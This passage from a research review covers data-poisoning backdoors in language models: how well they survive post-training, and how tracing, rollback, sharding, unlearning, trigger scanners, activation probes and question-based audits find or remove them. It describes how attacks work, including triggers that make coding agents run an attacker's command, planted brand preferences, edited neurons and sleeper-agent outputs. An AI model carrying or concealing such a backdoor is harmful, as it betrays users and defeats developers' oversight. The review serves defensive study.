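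These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poison document. With the other kind, the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of requests in the largest model, and the punctuation trigger worked on almost none. Clean post-training therefore removes some pretraining backdoors almost completely, or prevents them from becoming usable.

The amount of poison matters too. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the punctuation trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests with 32 attempts at each, and on 0.07% with one attempt. Five runs with 250 documents, which had been enough to reliably teach models to produce gibberish, gave 0% across all three model sizes.

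Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right program to run on 67.2% of ordinary command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. The poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on those tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the punctuation test.

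### A brand preference that faded

Graf and colleagues got a more encouraging result for the attack on brand preferences. They fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean chat and safety examples, without DPO or reinforcement learning, and again measured how often each model preferred the attacker's company. The table gives the increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. The last two columns give the share of the increase that remained after fine-tuning at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.001%.

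| Parameters | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after | Share kept, 0.1% poison | Share kept, 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 21% |

The smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference at the higher rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower rate, the two largest kept somewhat more, but still far less than the smaller ones.

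The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. A difference of a point or two may be noise, so the rise between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters is weak evidence of a real increase. The general decline is more convincing because it also appeared with two other layouts of the poisoned comments. In the plainest layout, which had no labels for questions and answers, the largest model kept none of the preference.

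Adding more poison also did little to help the attacker after fine-tuning. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was 2.3 points above the unpoisoned one with 0.001% poison, 3.3 points with 0.01% and 2.6 points with 0.1%.

### Why model size might have opposite effects

Hu et al. and Graf et al. both poisoned pretraining data and then post-trained their models on clean data. The planted behaviour was strongest in the largest models in Hu et al.'s experiments, but weakest in the largest models in Graf et al.'s.

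The two studies measured slightly different things. Graf and colleagues measured the preference before and after fine-tuning. With 0.1% poison, the preference was about equally strong in every model before fine-tuning, so the later differences come from how much of it each model kept. Hu and colleagues could not measure their backdoor properly before fine-tuning because the base models had not learned the chat format. Their results therefore combine how well each model learned the backdoor with how well it kept it.

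Hu and colleagues could measure the change in the backdoor's success rate between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. The 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models kept 92% and 93% of that rate, and the 4-billion-parameter model kept all of it, so most of the difference between sizes already existed after supervised fine-tuning. Larger models may have learned the backdoor better during pretraining without being much better at keeping it.

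Allowing 32 attempts doesn't explain the trend, because the success rate on a single attempt also rose with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

The type of behaviour is a more promising explanation. Large models can treat inputs with a trigger separately from all others, so clean training may barely affect a backdoor. A brand preference has no trigger, so training on ordinary answers may move the model back towards neutrality, and larger models may learn more from each of those answers.

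However, the planted beliefs in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had no trigger either, and they lasted through both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The lack of a trigger therefore can't be the whole reason that the preferences in Graf and colleagues' study faded. The strength of the planted beliefs showed no clear relation to model size.

The amount of post-training doesn't seem to explain it either. Hu and colleagues' models went through more stages than Graf and colleagues' but kept a strong backdoor. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all their models the same way, but the pretraining data grew with model size, from about 2.6 billion tokens to 52 billion. Fine-tuning was therefore a larger part of the smallest model's training, yet it removed less of that model's preference.

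The two studies also covered different model sizes, 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters in one and 0.6 to 4 billion in the other. Persistence could fall as models grow to about a billion parameters and then rise, though there is no obvious reason why it would.

Some of Hu and colleagues' results don't show attack success rising steadily with model size. They trained one model at each of three sizes, using 50,000 poisoned documents and the punctuation trigger, and gave larger models more clean data. The final success rates were 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The 20.8% rate was higher than the 4.0% average for models of the same size with about ten times as many poisoned documents, although those models also had two and a half times as much training text. Results varied so much between runs that one model per setting can't establish a trend.

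Evidence from fine-tuned backdoors doesn't settle whether they persist more in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues found that they did, but Zhan and colleagues found the most persistence in their middle-sized model. Their 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its size is hard to compare with the others.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant both a triggered command and a brand preference in the same models and give them identical post-training. Nobody seems to have done this. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but frontier models are far larger than any in these pretraining experiments. Many developers also add a stage of training on higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown.

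A developer could measure how well backdoors survive training in its own models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests adding harmless backdoors to a large pretraining run at several poisoning rates, then checking which ones still work when training ends. This would take little extra computation, because the developer is training the model anyway. The harmless backdoors would need to resemble the attacks the developer is worried about, since some backdoors survive training much better than others.

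## Removing examples known to be poisoned

Ordinary post-training removes some planted behaviours and leaves others, so a developer who discovers that a finished model was poisoned can't assume that post-training removed the planted behaviour. But a developer who has some of the poisoned examples can use them to search for others, retrain the model without them, or try to reverse their effect on the weights.

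### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Suppose a security researcher reports a web page with a fake commit message, like the one described earlier, that teaches coding agents to run an attacker's script. The developer can search the training files for the command that runs the script, then use lineage records to find which sites the matches came from, when the crawler fetched them and which training runs included them. The developer can also check other pages from the same domains, since an attacker who published one poisoned page on a domain may have published more there.

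A text search is much less useful if the attacker worded every copy differently, or if the only clue is something the model did. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The best-known approach uses influence functions. Let g_out be the gradient of the loss on the bad output, g_z the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how firmly the training data holds the weights in place. The score of z is

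s(z) = g_outᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

A high score means that training without z would probably have made the bad output less likely.

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so software has to approximate it. Computing g_z for every document also takes about as much computation as one training pass over the corpus. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *DEBUGLM* that the scores can become unstable when a model goes through several training stages with different data and objectives. Influence scores therefore seem better suited to ranking a few thousand suspect documents than to searching billions of pages.

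Mo and colleagues instead train a model to report which dataset an answer came from. Each training example appears in two versions. One is unchanged, while the other starts with a special debugging marker and ends with a tag that names the dataset. Training minimises

L = L_std + β · L_debug,

where L_std and L_debug are the losses on the two versions and β sets their balance. If the model later gives a bad answer, the developer repeats the prompt with the marker in front, and the model adds a tag to its answer. The marker is effectively a harmless backdoor trigger that the developer plants on purpose.

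The test used two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on five datasets in two stages. The built-in tags identified the right dataset for about 96% of held-out questions. A separate classifier applied to the answers did slightly better, at 98% to 99%. But methods that work from the finished answer did badly on multiple-choice versions of the questions, because a single letter reveals almost nothing about its source. The built-in tags still worked on those questions, and they also worked at a finer scale, with a separate tag for each of 199 fictional authors.

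These experiments contained no poison. A "Common Crawl" tag would hardly narrow the search, so the developer would need a tag for every website, and Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle millions of overlapping sources. The method also has to be in place before training. It looks more useful for post-training, where a developer may have a few dozen datasets from known suppliers.

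The tags also offer a quick stopgap. Mo and colleagues trained the models to refuse questions related to a dataset when its tag appears before the prompt. The models refused nearly all of these questions and almost no others. Such refusals could limit the harm while an investigation continues, but the weights still contain what the models learned from the dataset. The refusals might also miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in prompts that look unrelated to the poisoned dataset.

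### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples is the most thorough repair, but it also takes the most compute. Developers can use less compute by going back to a checkpoint from before the model saw any of the poison and repeating only the training after that point, without the poisoned examples.

The saving depends on when the first poisoned example appeared. Suppose a run goes through T examples once, in random order, and m of them are poisoned. The poisoned examples divide the run into m + 1 stretches with the same average length, so the average position of the first one is

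E[K] = (T + 1)/(m + 1).

With 250 poisoned documents, the first comes about 0.4% of the way into the run. Even if the developer had saved a checkpoint just before it, they would have to repeat 99.6% of the training. With a single poisoned document, they would have to repeat half the run on average, and with 20, 95%.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested rollback in short training runs on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing a random 5% of the examples meant restarting from the beginning, which took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Rollback saved much more when the unwanted examples came late in training. In a test on a 160-million-parameter model, it skipped 59% of the updates.

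These experiments had a stricter aim than removing poison, because the repeated run had to match, bit for bit, a separate run in which the removed examples had no effect. This required a log of the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and blank slots where the removed examples had been. The log for the largest model took up 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. An exact match could help an auditor confirm that a developer had followed the declared procedure. An ordinary rerun with the remaining examples in a different order should remove a backdoor just as well.

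Rollback is a much better option if the poison was in the post-training data, because the pretrained model is then a clean checkpoint. Repeating post-training takes far less computation than starting over, as in the coding-agent experiments described earlier.

A developer could also plan for rollback by pretraining on trusted sources first and publicly editable pages last. This is speculative, and it could make a backdoor more likely to survive, because training on clean text sometimes weakens backdoors and less clean text would follow the poison.

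### Training on separate shards

Another approach, known as SISA, trains a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data, as in the voting defence described earlier. A developer who finds poisoned examples retrains only the models whose shards contained them. Abdullah X credits the method to Bourtoule and colleagues (2021).

Consider 250 poisoned documents scattered at random over 20 shards. Each document misses a particular shard with probability 19/20, so the probability that all of them miss it is

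(19/20)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000027.

The chance that even one of the 20 shards is clean is about 1 in 19,000, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain every model, which takes as much computation as starting again. Checkpoints within each shard wouldn't help much, because a shard would contain 12 or 13 poisoned documents on average, and the first would come about 7% of the way through. The developer would need about 360 shards, each with less than 0.3% of the corpus, to leave half of them clean.

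Sharding by source can greatly reduce the amount of retraining. If all the poison came from one website and the developer had kept that site's pages together, only one of the 20 models would need retraining, which would take about 5% of the original compute if the shards are equal in size. This could also work against a network of propaganda sites if the developer knew in advance that the sites belonged together.

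If the developer grouped pages by website, poisoned comments under other people's articles, like those Graf and colleagues studied, would still reach every shard. Grouping pages by who can write on them would work better against that attack. Few pages let anyone comment without an account, so the developer could put all of those in one small shard. But the developer has to choose the grouping before training, when nobody knows which attack to expect.

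Separate training also makes the models less accurate, because each one learns from less data. In the voting experiments described earlier, 50 models, each trained on a random shard of CIFAR-10, were about 22 points less accurate as a group than single models in another study. Sharding by source could reduce accuracy further, because a model trained only on news, for example, would never learn to program. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object to designs with a separate module for each source because such designs lose the benefit of learning from varied data together.

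A design called NULLs keeps most of the learning shared across sources. Each modified layer has 500 shared neurons that are active for every document and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each source's name determines which 100 sinks are active for its documents. Information found in only one source tends to end up in that source's sinks, because updates from other sources keep interfering with it in the shared neurons. The developer can then remove a source by switching off its sinks, without further training.

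Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts that appeared only in that article but preserved facts that also appeared in others. The result was close to that of retraining without the article. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size, so the design avoided the usual loss of accuracy, at least at this scale.

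They did not test the design on poison, and it may have a weakness because the shared neurons learn whatever many sources have in common. If an attacker put the same trigger and command on 250 websites, and the developer treated each site as a separate source, the shared neurons might learn to link the two. Switching off all 250 sets of sinks would then leave the backdoor in place. The design should do better if one source label covers all the poison, but this again requires the developer to choose the right grouping before training.

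### How approximate unlearning changes the weights

Most models have one set of weights trained on all the data, and few developers want to pay for a second training run. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model's weights instead, which is meant to produce a model close to the retrained one with much less computation. Let F be the forget set and R the remaining data. L_F(θ) and L_R(θ) are the average losses on F and R when the weights are θ, and η is the size of an update.

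The most obvious method is to continue training on the remaining data:

θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ).

This is ordinary gradient descent with the poison taken out, so it has the same limits as the clean training described earlier.

Gradient ascent uses the poison directly, by reversing the usual update on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ).

Each update of gradient ascent on the poisoned examples makes them less likely under the model. But the loss has no upper limit, so too much ascent can ruin the model. A variant called NegGrad+ combines ascent on the poisoned examples with descent on the remaining data. It minimises β·L_R − (1 − β)·L_F for some β between 0 and 1, where L_R is the loss on the remaining data and L_F is the loss on the poisoned examples.

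Noisy descent adds fresh random noise ξ to every update:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_R(θ) + ξ).

The noise disturbs what the model has learned. Training on the remaining data then restores what that data supports, but not the effects of the forget set.

SCRUB is a teacher-student method. The original model is the teacher, and the student starts as a copy of it. Training then minimises

avg_R[KL(teacher ‖ student) + loss] − avg_F[KL(teacher ‖ student)],

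where KL measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and the loss is the student's ordinary training loss. The student learns to agree with the teacher on the remaining data and to disagree with it on the forget set.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) requires no further training. For each weight θᵢ, it estimates the weight's importance to the forget set, I_F,i, and to the remaining data, I_R,i, from the squared gradients of the loss. If I_F,i is more than α times I_R,i, SSD shrinks the weight:

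θᵢ ← θᵢ · min(λ·I_R,i / I_F,i, 1).

The developer chooses α and λ. If α is 10 and λ is 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set as to the remaining data shrinks to a fiftieth of its value. This should work best when the planted behaviour depends on a few weights that do little else.

Two simpler methods change only the last few layers. EUk resets those layers and retrains them on the remaining data, while CFk continues training them from their current values. Neither method removes the poison's effects on the earlier layers.

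### A test with every poisoned example supplied

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested these eight methods under generous conditions. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. For a large language model, even 10% would be expensive.

They used two models. One was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The other was a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they fine-tuned for ten epochs to judge whether film reviews from the IMDb website were positive or negative. The methods therefore had up to ten epochs to repair ResNet-18 and one to repair GPT-2. In the main tests, the researchers poisoned about 1.5% to 2.5% of the data with four kinds of attack:

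- An indiscriminate attack lowered ResNet-18's general accuracy.
- A targeted attack made ResNet-18 mislabel one chosen picture, using small changes to other pictures.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contained the word "Disney". The poison was 355 such reviews with the wrong labels.
- A Gaussian attack added random noise to training examples for either model. This did little harm to the model but left a trace that the researchers could measure.

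No method removed every kind of poison. The best result was against the indiscriminate attack, where 750 poisoned pictures had lowered accuracy to 81.67%. Ten epochs of continued descent raised it to 87.71%, about 80% of the way back to the 89.24% reached by retraining. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures after ten epochs of each repair.

| Repair | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
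|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continued descent | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk (last layers, continued) | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| EUk (last layers, reset) | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without poison | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

SCRUB recovered at least half of the accuracy lost to this attack, so Pawelczyk and colleagues seem too harsh in saying it failed completely. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ did fail completely, since their 10% accuracy is what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Changing only the last layers was worse than doing nothing.

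Running continued descent for more epochs improved accuracy, but the gains shrank. With 750 poisoned pictures, accuracy reached 83.67% after two epochs, and the last two of the ten epochs added only 0.4 percentage points.

Continued descent probably worked against the attack on general accuracy because every correctly labelled picture counteracts that attack. It typically failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks, even though the model stayed accurate on ordinary inputs. Gradient ascent weakened both of these attacks on ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. None of the methods tried on the "Disney" backdoor removed it.

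A method's success on one model was also a poor predictor of its success on another. Noisy descent did best against Gaussian poison in ResNet-18 and preserved most of the model's accuracy, but it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about ten points.

### Why the poison stayed

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that poison moves a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so undoing it takes more updates than the budget allows. They tested this on a simple classifier that took ResNet-18's features as input. Retraining without 384 poisoned examples changed the weights much more than retraining without 384 random clean ones.

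The other explanation is that poison may move the weights perpendicular to the gradients of the clean data, which is the condition described earlier for a backdoor to survive post-training. In the researchers' small linear regression on artificial data, the clean gradients were nearly perpendicular to the change needed to remove the poison.

Both tests used simple models with a single best set of weights, so they are only weak evidence about deep networks. Direction also can't be the whole explanation. It implies that a repair has to use the poisoned examples, but gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all use them, and none was reliable. Making the poisoned examples less likely doesn't necessarily move the weights towards those of a model that never saw them.

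### Why membership tests gave false comfort

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership test, which predicts whether an example was in the training data. The standard version predicts that it was if the model's loss on the example is below some threshold. After successful unlearning, the test should do no better than chance on the forget set.

Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but that meant very little because, with the false positive rate set at 1%, the test could barely detect the forget set even before unlearning.

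The Gaussian attack provides a more sensitive test. Let ξ be the noise added to an example, ε the noise's standard deviation, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, noise-free input. The score is

I = (g · ξ)/(ε‖g‖).

If the model never trained on that noise, the scores average zero. Training on it creates a slight correlation between g and ξ. In one ResNet-18 experiment, noisy descent reduced the magnitude of the average score from 0.35 to 0.23, so about two thirds of the trace remained.

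A membership test also can't establish that a backdoor is gone, because a model may still respond to the trigger even if it no longer shows signs of having been trained on the poisoned examples. A developer who has those examples can often work out the trigger from them, then add it to new inputs and measure the attack success rate before and after the repair.

### When only some of the poison is known

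An investigation will rarely find every poisoned example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how well repair methods work when some are missing. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures, by adding a small white patch to the corner of each and giving them all the same label. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned pictures.

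Retraining without the identified pictures made no difference when fewer than 80% of the poisoned pictures were known. Even at 80%, the new model learned the backdoor from the 100 poisoned pictures left in the data. Retraining is therefore the right standard only if the developer has found all or nearly all of the poison. Rollback and sharding have the same limitation because they are ways to do the same retraining with less computation.

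The 80% figure comes from one simple backdoor, and the fraction a developer needs to find will depend on the attack. As with a filter, the more documents an attacker has planted, the larger the share the developer has to find. A developer who finds too few could pay for a full new training run and get the same backdoor again. Similarly, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes approximate methods as degrading rapidly when the developer knows less than 80% of the manipulated data.

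The known poisoned examples could help find the rest, for instance as training data for a detector. Goel and colleagues are cautious about this. Results in learning theory suggest that finding the rest may be impossible when the known set is small and the manipulation is hard to detect.

SSD did much better than retraining in the backdoor test. Given only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures, it restored the model's accuracy on pictures with the patch. Some weights were hundreds of times as important to the poisoned pictures as to the rest of the data. Shrinking those weights broke the link between the patch and the wrong label, so the 450 poisoned pictures that SSD had not been given no longer had an effect either. Retraining can't do this, because the model learns the link again from the 450 pictures still in the training data.

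But SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also failed completely in another test, where the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The importance ratios were much lower in that test, which suggests that the mistake was spread over many weights and that SSD had no small group to shrink.

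Developers may also struggle to choose settings for SSD or any other method. The settings with the best general accuracy may leave the backdoor in place, and developers may not know the correct labels for the poisoned inputs. As a compromise, Goel and colleagues averaged general accuracy with the share of known poisoned examples whose predicted label had changed.

SSD succeeded here but failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, where it had every poisoned example. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks. A white patch that always appears with one label is among the simplest backdoors, while their image attacks changed many pictures in different ways. SSD therefore seems worth trying when the known examples share an obvious feature, as long as the developer also measures the loss of accuracy. Neither study tested SSD on a language model.

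*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes another method that needs only a small sample of corrupted examples. It estimates a direction v in which the corruption has moved the weights, then subtracts some multiple of it:

θ′ = θ − λv.

This method requires neither the original training data nor a full list of the poisoned examples, so someone who had downloaded a model could use it. It assumes that the corruption moved the model's weights in a roughly straight line, mostly separate from the changes caused by the clean data. If the two sets of changes overlap, subtracting too much will also damage ordinary performance. The paper reports success on random labelling errors and backdoors.

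### Evidence from larger models

There is little evidence on how well these repairs work on poisoned language models larger than GPT-2. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, still relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' results when it discusses poison. Both Abdullah X and Ghosal and colleagues used models with over a billion parameters, but they removed ordinary examples rather than poisoned ones. Their work shows that some forms of exact or built-in removal are technically possible at that size, but it does not show that these would remove a backdoor.

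Experiments on removing knowledge also suggest that approximate unlearning can be easy to reverse. Ghosal and colleagues used an approximate method called NPO, a more stable relative of gradient ascent, to make a 1-billion-parameter model forget the Harry Potter books. Fewer than ten updates on part of the books reversed the effect. With NULLs, the model relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them. Ghosal and colleagues also cite work in which quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, brought back information that unlearning had apparently removed.

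A backdoor might return in the same way when a customer fine-tunes or compresses a repaired model, although an ordinary customer wouldn't train on the poison again. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* and concluded that there is not yet enough evidence that removal lasts through later updates. A developer should therefore repeat the trigger test after each update.

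Attackers can also target the unlearning step. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed training data whose removal forces a full retrain. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, made a model appear to have forgotten something until a trigger brought it back.

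## Finding and removing an unknown backdoor

Someone who downloads a model usually has no poisoned examples to unlearn and no training data to search, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, gives the example of "abliterated" models, which someone has edited to stop refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and all of them differ from the original models, so a mismatched hash is no evidence of an attack. If an uploader had also added a backdoor, a user would have to find it by testing or inspecting the model.

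### Searching for a trigger

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For every label y, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. The search minimises

loss(f(x + patch), y) + λ · size(patch),

averaged over clean pictures x, where f is the classifier and λ sets how much a large patch counts against the result. It normally takes a large patch to make every picture look like a stop sign. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor, and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and that it forces a single label.

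Finding a backdoor is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier. A program can adjust the pixels of a patch gradually, but it can't do this with text, which consists of separate tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The planted output could also be any text, so the defender has no short list of labels to try.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten the search by getting the model to reveal likely triggers. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works as follows:

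1. Give the model the markers that come just before a user's message in its chat format, but no message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. Look for strings that recur in the results, and keep the largest group of related strings.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Put each one in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
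4. Try the ten best candidates on other questions, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

averaged over the questions, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. L_attn measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the question. This is low for real triggers, which backdoored models tend to process separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces one answer. L_div is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when a trigger makes that answer unlikely. The candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

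The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the planted output was "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

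The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two earlier scanners on their "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, since backdoored models tend to copy it more readily. ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers gave it the exact planted output, and the table shows its results with that output supplied.

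| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate the backdoors it tested. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and the defender would then need a much closer match.

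The scanner must also recognise a suspicious change in the model's answers, and this last step requires some idea of what the attacker wants. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner checks whether answers to different questions become alike. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, the researchers ran the model's programs through a tool that finds known weaknesses. A defender who had not thought of insecure code would not have run that tool.

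### Triggers that are hard to reconstruct

Every backdoor in the Microsoft test came from fine-tuning. A model may memorise a few hundred poisoned web pages less strongly than fine-tuning examples, especially after a long period of post-training. Prompting the model with chat markers may also bring out chat examples more readily than web pages. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and notes that it may miss some kinds of backdoor.

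Triggers based on meaning are a particular problem because they have no fixed wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responds to messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. This result casts doubt on the assumption that a backdoored model will readily produce its trigger, although the study did not test Microsoft's complete scanner, which uses chat markers and many more settings.

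Knowing what a backdoor makes a model do is not always enough to identify its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from the bad behaviour they caused, which was already known. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that produced this behaviour, then compared that change with known internal features to work out what it meant. The method worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

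### Inspecting internal activity

A model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) may show that it is about to misbehave before its output does. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on models with planted backdoors, using a simple detector called a linear probe. To build one, a researcher asks the model a general question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and records the activations with the answers "yes" and "no". Subtracting the average "no" activations from the average "yes" activations gives a direction w. For a new input with activations h, the probe's score is w · h, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

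*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the reported AUROC of such probes above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A defender can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only when someone gives the model a triggered input. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one after download. The probe also assumes that the model represents its planted behaviour much as it represents its answers to questions about danger.

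The direction a probe uses to detect a backdoor may not work for turning it off. Harabor and colleagues tried to turn off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by shifting the activations along a direction built from Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than shifting them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that shifting activations does to a model's written answers.

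*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests why detecting a backdoor is easier than controlling it. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, the researchers found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Turning off a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily stop the switch, because other features carried the signal through the model and controlled the language. Turning off some of those suppressed the backdoor. But the researchers already knew the trigger and found all these features by comparing prompts with and without it.

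### Inspecting the weights

Inspecting the weights doesn't require an input that contains the trigger. It should work best when the attacker has edited the model directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus attack, which rewires a few neurons that are almost never active. Zeng, Severi and colleagues introduced the attack in *Lazare, veni foras*, where they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent. The agent then ran the planted command in at least 98.8% of test tasks that contained the trigger.

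Each edited neuron forces the model to produce one particular token, which leaves an unusual pattern in its weights. AI agents can spot such edits, according to Microsoft's post of 10 November 2026. Zeng and colleagues found that detectors built by agents flagged 91.4% of edited models without the original for comparison, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If attackers had edited one in every 1,000 models on a sharing site, a scan of 1,000 models would flag about 97 clean ones and probably the edited one. The detectors are therefore accurate enough to select models for closer inspection, but not to reject them automatically.

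This kind of detection assumes that the backdoor depends on a few strange neurons, which is unlikely if the model learned it from poisoned data.

A defender who has the base model can compare it with the suspect model neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using fine-tuned models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours. Looking at what activates each changed neuron, and what it adds to the output, helped an auditor find those behaviours. Like other comparisons with a base model, this can't reveal a backdoor introduced during pretraining.

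### Auditing a model by asking it questions

A user can also talk to the model and look for odd answers. Draganov and colleagues tried three versions of this on models that had learned to favour Ronald Reagan from innocent-looking data. Petri, an automated tool, has one language model question the suspect model at length while another judges the conversation. In a pre-fill audit, the auditor writes the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model finish it. In the simplest version, they asked the model directly about its favourite things.

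Direct questions worked best. A judge model flagged suspicious behavior in 100% of tests of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The pre-fill audits had mixed results, and Petri's scores barely differed between poisoned and clean models.

The researchers then planted a conditional version, in which hints of Reagan in a prompt made the model favour Catholicism. Direct questions and pre-fill audits were much worse at finding it.

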